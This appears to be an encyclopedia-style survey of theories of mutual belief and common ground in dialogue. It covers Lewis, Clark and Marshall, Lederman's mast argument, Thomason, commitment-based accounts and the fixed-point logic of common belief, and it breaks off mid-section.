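# Mutual belief in dialogue: all-or-nothing, graded or held by default

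## What mutual belief is

Two or more agents mutually believe a proposition when all of them believe it, all of them believe that all of them believe it, and so on without end. Philosophers developed the idea in the late 1960s and early 1970s to explain what a convention is and what speakers mean by their words. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have since used it to explain how people and machines coordinate, and how participants in a conversation keep track of what they can take for granted.

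Authors disagree about what kind of state mutual belief is. Some treat it as all-or-nothing, so that a group either has it or lacks it. Others hold that it comes in degrees, as confidence does, or that people assume it by default until something in the dialogue gives them reason to drop it.

### Shared, nested and mutual belief

To believe a proposition p is to take it to be true. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be mistaken, which is one reason to use belief as the basic concept here. Two people may both believe that Napoleon was Greek and talk to each other on that assumption without any trouble.

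A *nested belief* is a belief about another agent's belief. Its *depth* is the number of beliefs it contains, counting the outermost one. "Ann believes that Bob believes p" has depth two, and "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p" has depth three.

A group has a *shared belief* that p when everyone in it believes p, whatever they think the others believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men believe it, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty had emailed them together, each could also have seen that she was telling the other.

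Shared belief in p, written Ep, means that everyone in the group believes p. The next level, EEp, means that everyone believes that everyone believes p. *Mutual belief* is the whole series Ep, EEp, EEEp and so on, so it fails if any term is missing. For two people, the first four levels contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 separate beliefs, 30 in all, by the count of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and for ten people the total passes 11,000. Many of these beliefs are redundant if the agents know their own minds, since Ann's belief that she believes p adds nothing to her believing it. For a pair, that leaves two new beliefs at each level, one for each person.

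Neither member of the pair can inspect the whole series, because half of it consists of the other's beliefs. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, therefore distinguished the view of an all-knowing observer from that of a participant. The participant has only a *one-sided mutual belief*, which is a single agent's belief, possibly false, that the group mutually believes p. Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, describes a father and son looking at a shell on a beach. The father thinks they mutually believe it is a snail shell, and the son thinks they mutually believe it is a conch. Each acts on his own belief, and the mismatch becomes apparent only when the father later mentions "the snail shell" and the son asks which one.

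If both had held the one-sided belief about the same proposition, they would have had a mutual belief. Each would believe Ep, EEp and every later term, so every term from the second onward would be true. Each would also believe that he himself believes p, which normally means that he does, so Ep would be true too. In the beach example they have no mutual belief because their one-sided beliefs have different contents.

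Authors use "mutual" and "common" in conflicting ways. The philosopher David Lewis wrote of "common knowledge" in 1969. In 1972 Stephen Schiffer used "mutual knowledge" for the endless series, and Clark and Marshall follow Schiffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses "mutual" for the first level alone. In its example, students who each know privately that the instructor will be late have mutual knowledge of it, and they acquire common knowledge when one of them says so aloud. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, numbers the levels of "mutual belief" and calls the full series "common belief", a usage that is now standard in much of the technical work. Lederman's "common belief" is what this report calls mutual belief, and Lederman's first-level "mutual belief" is what it calls shared belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish (1979) use "mutual belief"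 for a series that stops at the third level.

### Ann, Bob and the channel that loses messages

Ann has learned that a meeting has moved from room 1 to room 2. Bob still expects it in room 1. Ann sends him a message over a channel that loses each message with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Both know the loss rate, but a sender isn't told when a message is lost. Let p be the proposition that the meeting is in room 2. Their goal is to end up in the same room.

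Suppose first that both apply a strict standard, under which a sender does not believe a message has arrived until an answer proves it.

If the channel loses Ann's message, the first level fails. Ann believes p, Bob does not, and Bob goes to room 1.

If the message arrives, both believe p, so Ep holds. Bob also believes that Ann believes p, because she has just told him. But Ann has heard nothing back, so by the strict standard she does not believe that Bob believes p. EEp fails only because she lacks this belief. As a result, she may walk to room 1 to fetch Bob when he is already in room 2.

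Bob then replies that he got the message, and his reply arrives. Ann now believes that Bob believes p, which completes the second level. She also believes that Bob believes that she believes p, since he was replying to her. But Bob cannot tell whether his reply arrived, so he does not believe that Ann believes that he believes p, and EEEp fails on his side. He cannot rule out that she is on her way to room 1 to look for him, though she has no such plan.

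A confirmation from Ann would complete the third level but leave the fourth unsettled for her. Each delivered message adds one level, so no finite number of messages completes the series. The probability that every message arrives also falls as more are sent, from 0.9 for the first message to 0.81 for the first two and about 0.73 for the first three.

In all of these failures, somebody lacks a belief. A level can also fail because somebody holds a false belief, and then the agents may be fully confident but mistaken. Clark and Marshall built a series of such cases about another Ann and Bob, using the question "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" In the morning, the two read in the paper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*, and they discuss it. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*.

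In one version, Bob circles the correction in red, and Ann later finds the circled page without Bob knowing. Both have the right film in mind, and Ann knows that Bob does. But Bob thinks she is still relying on the early edition, so he will probably take her question to be about *A Day at the Races*. In the next version, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and secretly watches Bob find her mark. Bob knows that Ann has the right film in mind, and she knows that he knows. But he thinks she believes he is still relying on the early edition, so he may answer about the wrong film. A further version of the example uses a mirror.

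For any nested belief that Ann has made sure of, one can write a story in which her belief holds but Bob's matching one does not, so in principle no finite number of levels is enough to rule out a failure. But even Clark and Marshall expected that when the fourth level holds, the rest will nearly always hold too. Bach and Harnish allowed for failures at level four or beyond mainly among spies and "deceptive intimates".

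### Lewis's alternative to the endless list

An agent who checked the series term by term would never finish, yet people ask questions about films in a few seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox. Clark concludes that the endless list cannot describe anybody's mental state, because holding all those beliefs would require an infinitely large mind. Lederman replies that people have infinitely many beliefs anyway, since they know, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the unicorn beliefs all follow from one obvious fact, that there are no unicorns, and a defender of mutual belief needs to identify a comparable fact from which all the nested beliefs follow.

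Lewis had already proposed one in his book *Convention*. The source is a situation that is out in the open. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out the definition and what it needs. In Lewis's sense, p is common knowledge in a group if some situation s actually holds such that:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that s holds;
2. s indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that s holds;
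3. s indicates to everyone that p.

Here, a situation s "indicates" a proposition p to an agent if having reason to believe that s holds would itself give the agent reason to believe p.

Suppose Ann had told Bob across a table that the meeting is in room 2, and let s be that situation. Both have reason to believe that s holds, and s indicates p to both, so both have reason to believe p, which is the first level. Because Bob is sitting there listening, s also indicates to Ann that he has reason to believe that s holds. If she has reason to think that he draws from s what she draws from it, then s indicates to her that he has reason to believe p. So she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe p, which is her half of the second level. Bob can reason the same way about her. Repeating these steps with the new conclusion in place of p gives the third level, then the fourth, and so on,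 so three conditions can replace an infinite list.

They do so only with help from background assumptions. Lewis required the members of the group to be rational and to have reason to believe that they share enough background information and standards of inductive reasoning for s to indicate the same things to all of them. If Bob regards everything Ann says about rooms as a joke, her statement does not indicate p to him, and if she suspects that he regards it that way, the second level is in doubt. In Clark and Marshall's example of two people looking at a candle between them, each has to assume that they are looking at the same time and that the other is paying attention and is rational.

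Lewis's own proof had a gap. He did not derive the step from "s indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe s" to "s indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe p", and the whole argument depends on it. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden (2003) filled the gap with extra axioms. One of them states the shared standards: if s indicates something to Ann, then Ann has reason to believe that s indicates it to Bob. Vromen keeps that axiom but derives the others by treating reasons as objects that can combine. A reason to believe that s implies p combines with a reason to believe s to make a new reason to believe p, which seems to be what Lewis's word "thereby" requires. In a seminar talk, *LIRa session*, Vromen reports checking the results in the proof checker Lean 4. The same work produced counterexamples to a rival reconstruction by Giacomo Sillari.

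The three conditions generate an endless series of reasons to believe, but someone can have excellent reason to believe a thing without believing it. Lewis described the series as a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning, and thought that people form only the first few levels of real belief. Full mutual belief would follow if all the agents believed everything they had reason to believe, and if the same situation s also made that fact about them open to everyone. Cubitt and Sugden state this result and regard the assumption as unrealistic. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", since what the group has reason to believe need not be true.

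Conversely, the endless list can hold without Lewis's state. Clark imagines that a father and son both believe that they mutually believe the father will be home at six. Each relies on a note he left for the other, but the son never read the father's note and the father never got the son's. Every item on the list can be true of them by luck, but no common situation supports it, and Clark concludes that neither is justified.

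Having reason to believe something also leaves more room for doubt than knowing it does. Lederman describes two contestants looking at a mast 300 cm tall, plainly taller than 100 cm. Each knows that the mast may look slightly shorter to the other. So, for all the first contestant knows, it looks slightly shorter to the second, who in that case could not rule out that it looks shorter still to the first. Enough repetitions of this step reach a height below 100 cm, and the series of knowledge breaks off. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, answer that people can have reason to believe something without ruling out that it is false, so Lewis's series can continue where the series of knowledge stops. They assume that the contestants' open view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. Their argument therefore shows that Lewis's series can hold without the series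 of knowledge, but not how often it holds among people.

For the unreliable channel, let s now be the situation that Ann's message has reached Bob and he has read it. If a nine-in-ten chance gives Ann enough reason to believe that s holds, a single delivered message can satisfy all three conditions, provided they both know the loss rate and reason in the same way. By the strict standard, Ann lacks enough reason until Bob replies, so the first condition fails. Lewis did not settle how strong a reason must be.

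### Four ways to be less than certain

According to Clark and Marshall, agents with weaker evidence for a common situation have to assume more to reach mutual knowledge. Ann assumes little when she and Bob talk face to face, but over the channel she has to assume that the message arrived, so her mutual belief with Bob is to that extent less than certain. "Less than certain" can mean four different things.

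- **A probability.** Ann believes to degree 0.9 that Bob has the message, and the mutual belief consists of such degrees of belief, stacked in the same way as the outright ones.
- **A default.** Ann concludes outright that she and Bob mutually believe p, because nothing suggests that the message went astray, and she gives the conclusion up if he asks why room 1 is empty.
- **A rank of evidence.** Ann puts no number on anything, but counts a reply from Bob as better support than his silence, so that the better-supported belief wins when two conflict.
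- **Uncertainty about whether the mutual belief exists.** The mutual belief is all-or-nothing, and Ann is unsure whether she and Bob have it.

Clark's remarks fit the last of these best. When a father and son look at a shell together, they have excellent evidence that its presence is common ground (information that both take for granted as shared), but poor evidence that its age is common ground too. Clark writes that people judge such evidence tacitly and recognize that pieces of common ground "range in likelihood from 0 to nearly 1".

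## Why dialogue might serve to establish mutual belief, and the case that it need not

A speaker who says "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" needs the hearer to pick out the right film, and much of the case for mutual belief starts from this requirement. In Clark and Marshall's stories about the corrected newspaper, the description can fail even though Ann and Bob both have the right film in mind, because Bob is wrong about what Ann believes.

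The last of their stories is about as complicated as a reader can follow. It begins like the one in which Ann finds Bob's red circle, except that Bob sees her find it. She spots him in a mirror, but he thinks she is unaware that he was watching. Both know that the film is *Monkey Business*, each knows that the other knows, and Bob also knows that Ann knows that he knows. But as far as he can tell, she believes that he still thinks she has *A Day at the Races* in mind, so she might expect him to understand her question that way. Ann has the nested beliefs down to depth four but lacks the one at depth five.

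To be misled, Bob would have to work all this out before answering, and few people would. A gap at a high level matters more when a mistake has serious consequences. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, describes two prisoners in separate wings of a prison. All the locks open if someone in each wing presses a button as the bell rings at noon on Sunday, but anyone who presses alone suffers for it. The prisoners find the plan in the library at different hours, so both know about the buttons, but neither has reason to expect the other to press.

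Suppose the woman now sees hidden-camera footage of the man reading the plan. She learns that he knows, but she should still hold back, because he doesn't know that she knows and so has no reason to press. Showing him footage of her, and then showing each of them footage of the other watching, moves the worry up a level each time without removing it. But with a phone call, they could easily arrange an escape. This contrast is a good reason to think that live dialogue gives people something they can't build up one level at a time. Nagel presents it as an argument for the standard account, on which that something is the endless series, and then rejects that account.

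### What an acknowledgement adds

Dialogue has a similar role in the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, from the 1970s. One can picture the common ground as the set of possibilities still open for the purposes of the conversation. Suppose the meeting might be in room 1, 2 or 3. When Ann asserts that it is in room 2, she proposes to drop the other two possibilities, and if Bob doesn't object, they are dropped. She can then say "bring the projector there" and rely on him to know where she means.

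Lederman recounts in an Oxford doctoral thesis that Stalnaker first described the common ground as what participants "mutually assume that they take for granted", and later gave it the full structure of mutual belief. The newspaper stories suggest why, since "there" can fail in all the ways that "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" can.

On this picture, Bob's silence is enough for Ann's assertion to be accepted. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) objected that this treats every utterance as if the hearer understood it clearly and completely. In real conversation, many utterances stay incomplete or half-understood until a later turn corrects or amplifies them. An "OK" from Bob is evidence that he heard Ann's assertion and accepts it, which the picture takes for granted. A bare "OK" is weaker evidence that he understood a definite description, since he could say it with the wrong film in mind.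 "*Monkey Business*? I've seen it twice" would be much better evidence, because it names the film in the hearing of both. A reply like this would settle which film was meant in every one of the newspaper stories.

Teams need acknowledgements for a different reason. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate without being a team, with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) had worked out what such a decision must involve in *On Acting Together*. In their example, one driver leads another until the follower knows his way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. If the leader then realizes he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up his intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If the follower recognizes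 the neighborhood, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering the leader.

The possibility of such private discoveries causes problems even when nobody makes one. If the leader takes a turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that the leader can no longer lead, and make other plans. If the follower stops with car trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Even if the leader would certainly stop, the follower may not realize this and so be afraid to pull over.

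One might try to repair the arrangement by requiring both drivers to keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it or never will. That fails too. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible must drop it at once, before any mutual belief about the matter exists. Levesque and colleagues therefore ask for less. An agent has a *weak goal* to bring about p if he still wants p, or if he thinks p has come true and wants this to be mutually believed, or if he thinks p will never come true and wants that to be mutually believed. Two agents are jointly committed to p when:

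1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want it to become true;
3. they go on mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for pursuing it has lapsed.

So when a team member privately concludes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible, his commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to making that conclusion mutually believed, which normally means telling the others. A follower who recognizes his street, for example, has to signal. The leader's answering wave matters too, because without it the follower can't tell whether he has met that commitment. Levesque and colleagues interpret "Uh-huh", "OK" and "Right" in the same way, as attempts to establish and maintain the mutual beliefs that acting together requires.

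The theory assumes, for simplicity, that team members can always reach mutual belief eventually. But over the unreliable channel, the strict standard would require Ann and Bob to keep confirming however many messages they exchanged. The failures in the convoy story also occur within the first few levels of belief about each other's beliefs. They are strong evidence that partners must tell each other what they find out, but much weaker evidence that they must establish an endless series of such levels.

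### Endless checks

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected in *Relevance*, their 1986 book on communication, that speakers who wanted to establish mutual knowledge "would have, in principle, to perform an infinite series of checks". This is the mutual knowledge paradox of Clark and Marshall, who saw little prospect of denying that checks take time or that people speak quickly. So either Ann takes less care to be understood than they had supposed, or she can be sure without going through the series.

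Gilbert Harman proposed a shorter definition, in which a pair mutually know p when they know that p and that q, where q is this very statement. Clark and Marshall compare it to two people looking at a photograph of an embezzling mayor and also at a picture of themselves looking at both pictures. But Ann still has to check whether she and Bob both know q, which means checking whether they both know that they both know q, and so on. She needs a single piece of evidence that supports every level at once, and Lewis's open situation was meant to be such evidence.

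Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, answers Sperber and Wilson with an analogy. People know, without considering the numbers one by one, that for every number there is a larger prime, even though showing that a particular large number is prime can be very hard. Similarly, a finite set of axioms such as Lewis's or Schiffer's can yield every level of mutual belief, including levels that nobody could hold in mind.

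Stalnaker defends the infinite series differently. He thinks of beliefs as ruling possibilities out, so it takes effort to keep a possibility open. Someone with six levels of belief but not the seventh would have to represent a situation in which exactly the seventh fails, and Stalnaker finds this far more demanding than having all the levels. Lederman replies in the thesis that people leave possibilities open all the time without representing them. Lederman's beliefs allow the number of stars to be any whole number above 100 trillion, and most of those numbers have never crossed Lederman's mind. If that is right, stopping at level six need not take any effort, and Stalnaker's argument gives no reason to expect the series to continue.

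Thomason thinks that the endless-checks objection has a better form, which the comparison with primes doesn't answer. The proof about primes applies one method to every number, whereas each level of mutual belief can fail separately, on new evidence. Suppose Ann tells Bob, "I'll be at home this afternoon." To know that he now knows this, she has to assume that he heard and understood her. For Bob to know that Ann knows that he knows, he has to make a further assumption, that she knows he heard and understood, and different evidence bears on it. A passing truck might drown out Ann's words. Even if Bob hears them, a blank look on his face might make Ann doubt that he understood. In principle, the series could hold up to any level and fail at the next.

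This is a fair criticism of Lewis's proof. Lewis derives all the levels from one assumption, that Ann and Bob draw the same conclusions from the situation. But a truck or a blank look can give either of them reason to doubt that assumption at one particular level. Thomason's own remedy is a logic in which each level holds unless there is reason to doubt it.

### Two people looking at a mast

Sperber and Wilson also complained that "the assumption of mutual knowledge may always be mistaken". Thomason regards Lederman's sailboat argument as related to this complaint but more sophisticated. In the argument, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are contestants on a game show. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage, and each has a button. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press, each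 wins $1,000. If both press when it isn't taller, each pays $100, as does anyone who presses alone. The new mast is 300 cm, so it is obviously taller.

The argument needs three premises, all of which the hosts have taught the contestants in public:

- Both contestants draw the logical conclusions that matter here.
- If the mast looks to be a certain height to one of them, that person can't rule out that it really is that height.
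- If the mast looks to be a certain height to one of them, that person can't rule out that it looks 3% shorter to the other.

The figure of 3% is an estimate. Lederman supposes that people correctly judge which of two masts is taller 80% of the time when the heights differ by that much, which is in line with published experiments on similar tasks. Being right 80% of the time is too little for knowledge. Any other fixed margin would do, though a smaller one would make the argument longer. It runs as follows:

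1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. He can't rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba.
2. Roman knows that if it does look 291 cm tall to her, she can't rule out that it looks 282 cm tall to him. So he can't rule out that she can't rule out 282 cm.
3. If it did look 282 cm tall to him, he couldn't rule out that it looks 274 cm tall to her. Both of them know this, and each knows that the other knows it, so the height drops again with one more level of nesting.
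4. The tenth level reaches 221 cm, the twentieth 163 cm and the thirty-seventh 97 cm.
5. Someone to whom the mast looked 97 cm tall couldn't rule out that it is 97 cm tall. So at the thirty-eighth level, Roman and Columba do not know that the mast is taller than the test.

Roman is never in doubt about how the mast looks to him. In the second step he reasons about what Columba can rule out, and her information about his experience is slightly inexact. Lederman's argument doesn't depend on Timothy Williamson's earlier claim, which many philosophers reject, that people often know something without knowing that they know it.

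An earlier version of the argument in the thesis, about a sapling that has to be taller than six inches, addresses the objection that the margin might shrink to nothing somewhere above the test height. If doubt could never spread below seven inches, for example, people would have to judge heights near seven inches with unlimited precision, and could reliably tell that a sapling of 7.00001 inches is taller than seven. The objection would also fail as soon as the hosts raised the test to eight inches, although a sapling nearly six feet tall would pass that test just as obviously.

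Lederman extends his argument about the height of masts to sound, which matters more for dialogue. Any two people hear volume, pitch and modulation slightly differently. Similar steps through these small differences lead to a level at which they don't know that the speaker uttered words rather than animal noises. If that is right, a public announcement doesn't produce the endless series either.

The argument for belief needs a further step, because people can believe more than they know. Roman and Columba might be convinced that the mast looks the same to both of them. Lederman replies in the thesis that their pressing the buttons seems perfectly rational, and an explanation that required them to be overconfident would not account for this. The argument for belief is therefore about ideal reasoners, who believe only what they are justified in believing. It also requires the 3% figure to be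 public, which it seldom is, so Lederman does not claim to have proved that people never have mutual beliefs. The argument challenges the assumption that when something is plainly out in the open, nothing in principle prevents ever higher levels of belief from holding. It does not apply to a theory that requires fewer than 37 levels or, according to Bozdag and Roy, to Lewis's theory, because that requires only reasons to believe.

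### Is it a sorites?

Thomason considers the resemblance between Lederman's argument and the sorites reason enough to distrust the argument. Both move from a harmless premise to a startling conclusion by many tiny steps. In the sorites, an ancient puzzle, taking away single grains never turns a heap into something else. Michael Dummett discussed a perceptual version. Suppose that a mast looks 300 cm tall to one person. A difference of a millimeter is too small to see, so the mast also looks 299.9 cm tall, and therefore 299.8 cm, and after enough steps it looks one centimeter tall.

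Lederman's argument is less like the sorites than it seems. The sorites concludes that the mast looks one centimeter tall, which is false, so at least one of its steps must be wrong. Lederman's argument ends with the failure of a thirty-eighth-level belief, which is surprising but not absurd. Lederman also gives a mathematical model in which all the premises are true together, and the premises of the sorites have no such model once one adds the obvious facts about how the mast looks.

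Thomason then discusses a version, suggested by a referee, that involves no perception and no vagueness. Someone tells Ann and Bob that they will get consecutive whole numbers greater than 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 3. Suppose we ask whether they mutually believe that neither number is above 10. Bob can't rule out that Ann has 4. If she had 4, she couldn't rule out that he has 5, and if he had 5, he couldn't rule out that she has 6. Each further level of belief raises the highest number that can't be ruled out by one, so seven levels hold and the eighth fails. With a limit of 1,000, 997 levels hold before one fails. However large the limit, their evidence doesn't support a mutual belief that neither number is above it.

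Thomason accepts that this version is not a sorites and compares it with the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can communicate only by unreliable messengers. The pair may be in a real quandary that calculation can't resolve. But people have other ways to form the beliefs they act on. They may settle on 10 because it is a salient number, or jump to the conclusion without a very good reason. They may also press a button as a hopeful gamble, without believing anything relevant.

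This rests on Thomason's view that people form practical beliefs for particular decisions and adjust them to the risk of acting on them. Someone who emails an accountant ordinarily believes that the message arrived. The sender stops believing this after realizing that a missed deadline would mean a large fine, and believes it again if the deadline moves, even with no new evidence about the email.

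This reply works better than it might seem to. If Ann and Bob each jump to the conclusion that they mutually believe the limit is 10, then they do mutually believe it, because two one-sided mutual beliefs with the same content make a mutual belief. But they lack evidence for it. Lederman's argument is about justified beliefs, while Thomason is willing to count beliefs that people adopt because they need them to make a decision. Much of the disagreement between Lederman and Thomason is about which kind of belief a theory of coordination should use.

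Lederman doubts that it needs either. Roman should press if he knows that Columba will, and he can know that from experience. People usually do their part when they can plainly see that an action would benefit everyone, just as they avoid walking into each other and don't drop the soup when a neighbor passes it. They predict one another much as they guess which way to turn an unfamiliar doorknob. Mutual knowledge wouldn't settle what Columba will do. Even if both contestants had mutual knowledge of the prizes and the height of the mast, and were mutually certain of each other's rationality, both might leave their buttons alone, since each would be right not to press if the other didn't.

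Nagel, who also rejects the endless series, thinks Lederman gives up too much by denying that cases of openness have any psychological feature in common. On Nagel's account, speaker and hearer form a unit with a division of labor. The speaker always chooses what the pair attends to, and the hearer always settles whether the pair accepts it, using backchannels, which are small responses such as a nod or "mm-hm". An acknowledgement would then decide what the two of them take to be so, rather than just add a level to a series.

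### Common ground as shared belief

If dialogue doesn't produce the endless series, common ground has to be something else. Lederman's thesis gives the simplest answer, that a proposition is common ground if and only if every participant accepts it for the purposes of the conversation. This definition doesn't mention what participants accept about each other, so on this definition common ground has the structure of shared belief. But acceptance can differ from belief. For example, guests at a party may all see toothpaste on the hostess's forehead but politely talk as if it weren't there.

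In one of the three cases that motivate the proposal, scientists find a community of people who lack the part of the brain that handles higher levels of nested belief. Lederman calls them "Luxembourgers". They shrug when asked what others believe that they believe others believe they believe. Stalnaker's account implies that they would have no practice of assertion, but they might well chat like anyone else.

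In another case, Sam leaves home for a few days. He knows that a neighbor's device will destroy his house at noon today or at noon tomorrow, depending on the toss of a coin. His wife is due at one o'clock today, so he leaves her a note about the device in the house. If she reads it, both of them will believe what it says. But Sam doesn't believe she will read it, because he doesn't believe the house will still be standing. The note can therefore inform her, but it can't produce mutual belief.

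The last case is an ordinary wedding speech. The speaker knows that some guests are whispering to their neighbors but doesn't know who is listening, and this doesn't change the speech.

Lederman presents these cases as reasons to look for another theory, not as refutations of Stalnaker's. But they make it hard to treat the endless series as a condition for communicating at all. The newspaper stories, however, suggest that it isn't enough for both people to hold the same belief. When Ann finds Bob's red circle without his knowing, both believe that the film is *Monkey Business*, and her question still misfires.

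Lederman could answer that Bob believes this but doesn't accept it for the conversation. One of the thesis's definitions of acceptance supports that answer, because it requires Bob to believe that Ann believes it too, and he doesn't. But in the story of the blue pencil mark, both believe it and each believes that the other does. The film is then common ground by that definition, and Bob may still answer about the wrong film. In the later article *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman suggests that conversation might depend on a small fixed number of levels of belief, perhaps two. That would account for most conversations, but not the one about the blue pencil mark.

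### Common ground as public commitment

The other substitute is based on what participants have publicly expressed and accepted as true, rather than on what they believe. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, call such information "grounded", which requires more than that an utterance was heard and understood. Information can be grounded in a group even if some members privately disagree, as long as they don't say so.

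Gaudou and colleagues give an example with three agents, A, B and C. A believes that C is smart, but tells B in private that C is not smart, and B agrees. When C joins them, A announces that C is smart, and both B and C accept it. If common ground were mutual belief, A would have to believe both that C is smart and that C is not. Gaudou and colleagues instead keep a separate record for each group. The record for a group of one is that agent's beliefs. In the example, the record for A and B contains "not smart", and the record for all three contains "smart". Each record has to be consistent, but nothing carries over automatically from a larger group's record to a smaller group's.

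Asher and Lascarides, in *Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue*, turn the example into a short exchange and treat it differently. A tells B that C is stupid when C can't hear, and B agrees. Later, when C can hear, A tells B that C is smart. They point out that A is disingenuous but not irrational. In their logic, a commitment to a group is also a commitment to every smaller group within it. So when A praises C in front of everyone, A is also committed to B that C is smart, which contradicts A's earlier commitment to B. Their logic allows commitments to contradict each other but requires beliefs to be consistent.

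Under a default called Sincerity, someone who is committed to a proposition normally believes it. B knows of both of A's commitments. Each would normally show what A believes, but they conflict, so B can conclude only that A is lying about something. C has heard only the praise and concludes that A means it.

This treatment gives an odd result if B says "That's right" to the praise as well. Asher and Lascarides define grounded content as whatever follows from the commitments of every participant. Both A and B would then have contradictory commitments, and since anything follows from a contradiction, everything would be grounded between them. The separate records of Gaudou and colleagues avoid this result.

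An acknowledgement, even an implicit one, matters on both accounts because it commits the hearer as well. In an example from Asher and Lascarides, A says that Max fell and B replies that John pushed him. By explaining the fall, B becomes committed to the claim that Max fell, without stating it. Shared commitments are therefore easier to observe than mutual beliefs, but they are less useful to a speaker who needs to predict what a hearer will think. In the newspaper stories, Ann wants to know which film Bob will have in mind, and his commitments help her only to the extent that they reveal his beliefs.

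Asher and Lascarides therefore keep mutual belief but derive it from shared commitment. If A and B are both committed to p, Sincerity implies that normally both believe p. Each can apply the same rule to the other, so each normally believes that the other believes p, and an induction extends this to every level. Speakers then normally mutually believe what they have publicly agreed on, with exceptions such as the remarks about C. The derivation assumes that A and B already mutually believe the rules of the logic, including Sincerity, so it explains how a conversation adds to their mutual beliefs but not how the first ones arose.

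## Mutual belief as all-or-nothing

On the simplest view, a group either mutually believes a proposition or doesn't. This view is attractive because it makes mutual beliefs easy to reason with. If Ann and Bob mutually believe that the meeting is in room 2 and that it starts at noon, they can combine the two beliefs, draw conclusions and act on them without asking how likely each belief is or how many levels of nested belief support it. Joint commitment, as Levesque and colleagues describe it, requires an all-or-nothing state like this, because at any moment the partners must be either still committed or free.

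Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, discuss a puzzle that shows what a group can work out from such a state. Their subject is *common knowledge*, the same endless series with "knows" in place of "believes". Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not his own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether any child can prove that his own forehead is muddy, and the children all answer at the same time.

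Suppose two children are muddy. Each sees mud on the other, so both already knew what the father announced. But each thought he might be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. After the announcement, a child who saw no mud would say "yes" to the first question. Both say "no", so each realizes that the other must see mud on him, and both say "yes" the second time.

When k children are muddy, the children need the first k levels of "everyone knows that someone is muddy", and before the father spoke they had only k − 1. His announcement supplies all the levels at once. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, defend the all-or-nothing notion for such cases as a convenient idealization. Any one group needs only finitely many levels, but a single notion covers groups of every size.

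### The fixed-point definition

Logicians usually write Cp for "the group mutually believes p", with C for "common". Instead of listing the levels, they can define Cp by an equation:

Cp = E(p and Cp)

A group mutually believes p (written Cp) when everyone in it believes both that p is true and that the group mutually believes p. This definition is circular, since it uses Cp to define Cp. *Formal semantics for mutual belief* (Colombetti, 1993) shows that the circularity is harmless, because one can construct the set of situations in which Cp holds from the beliefs of the individual agents.

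The construction uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. An agent believes a proposition if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Three worlds are enough for the case in which Ann sends one message and Bob doesn't reply:

| World | What happens | Ann considers possible, if strict | Ann considers possible, if trusting | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
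| *unmoved* | The meeting stays in room 1 and Ann sends nothing | *unmoved* | *unmoved* | *unmoved*, *lost* |
| *lost* | The meeting moves to room 2 and the channel loses Ann's message | *lost*, *arrived* | *arrived* | *unmoved*, *lost* |
| *arrived* | The meeting moves to room 2 and Bob gets the message | *lost*, *arrived* | *arrived* | *arrived* |

Unlike a strict Ann, a trusting Ann assumes that her message has arrived. Bob hears nothing in either *lost* or *unmoved*, so he can't tell them apart.

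As before, p is the proposition that the meeting is in room 2. To find the worlds in which they mutually believe p, we start with all three worlds and keep only those in which both believe p. That leaves *arrived*, since Bob doesn't believe p in the other two. We then keep only the worlds in which both believe that p is true and that the actual world is one of those left after the previous step, and we repeat this until it removes no more worlds.

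If Ann is strict, she considers *lost* possible even in *arrived*. Since *lost* has already dropped out, *arrived* drops out too, and they don't mutually believe p in any state. If she is trusting, both of them consider only *arrived* possible in *arrived*, so it remains after every round, and a single delivered message is enough to give them a mutual belief.

The remaining set is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. The empty set is also a fixed point, so the definition must specify the greatest one.

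Each round corresponds to one level of the series, and with finitely many worlds the rounds must end. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) report in *Common knowledge revisited* that in any system whose agents can be in only finitely many states, common knowledge is likewise equivalent to some finite level. Lismont and Mongin add that a finite procedure can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of the logic. In their view, agents with a mutual belief can derive the thousandth level but need not have done so. Like Thomason's comparison with primes, this answers the endless-checks objection but not the worry that the evidence may run out at some level.

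### The induction rule and conjunction

One can often skip the rounds by using the *induction rule*. If everyone believes both q and p in every world where q is true, then the group mutually believes p in all those worlds.

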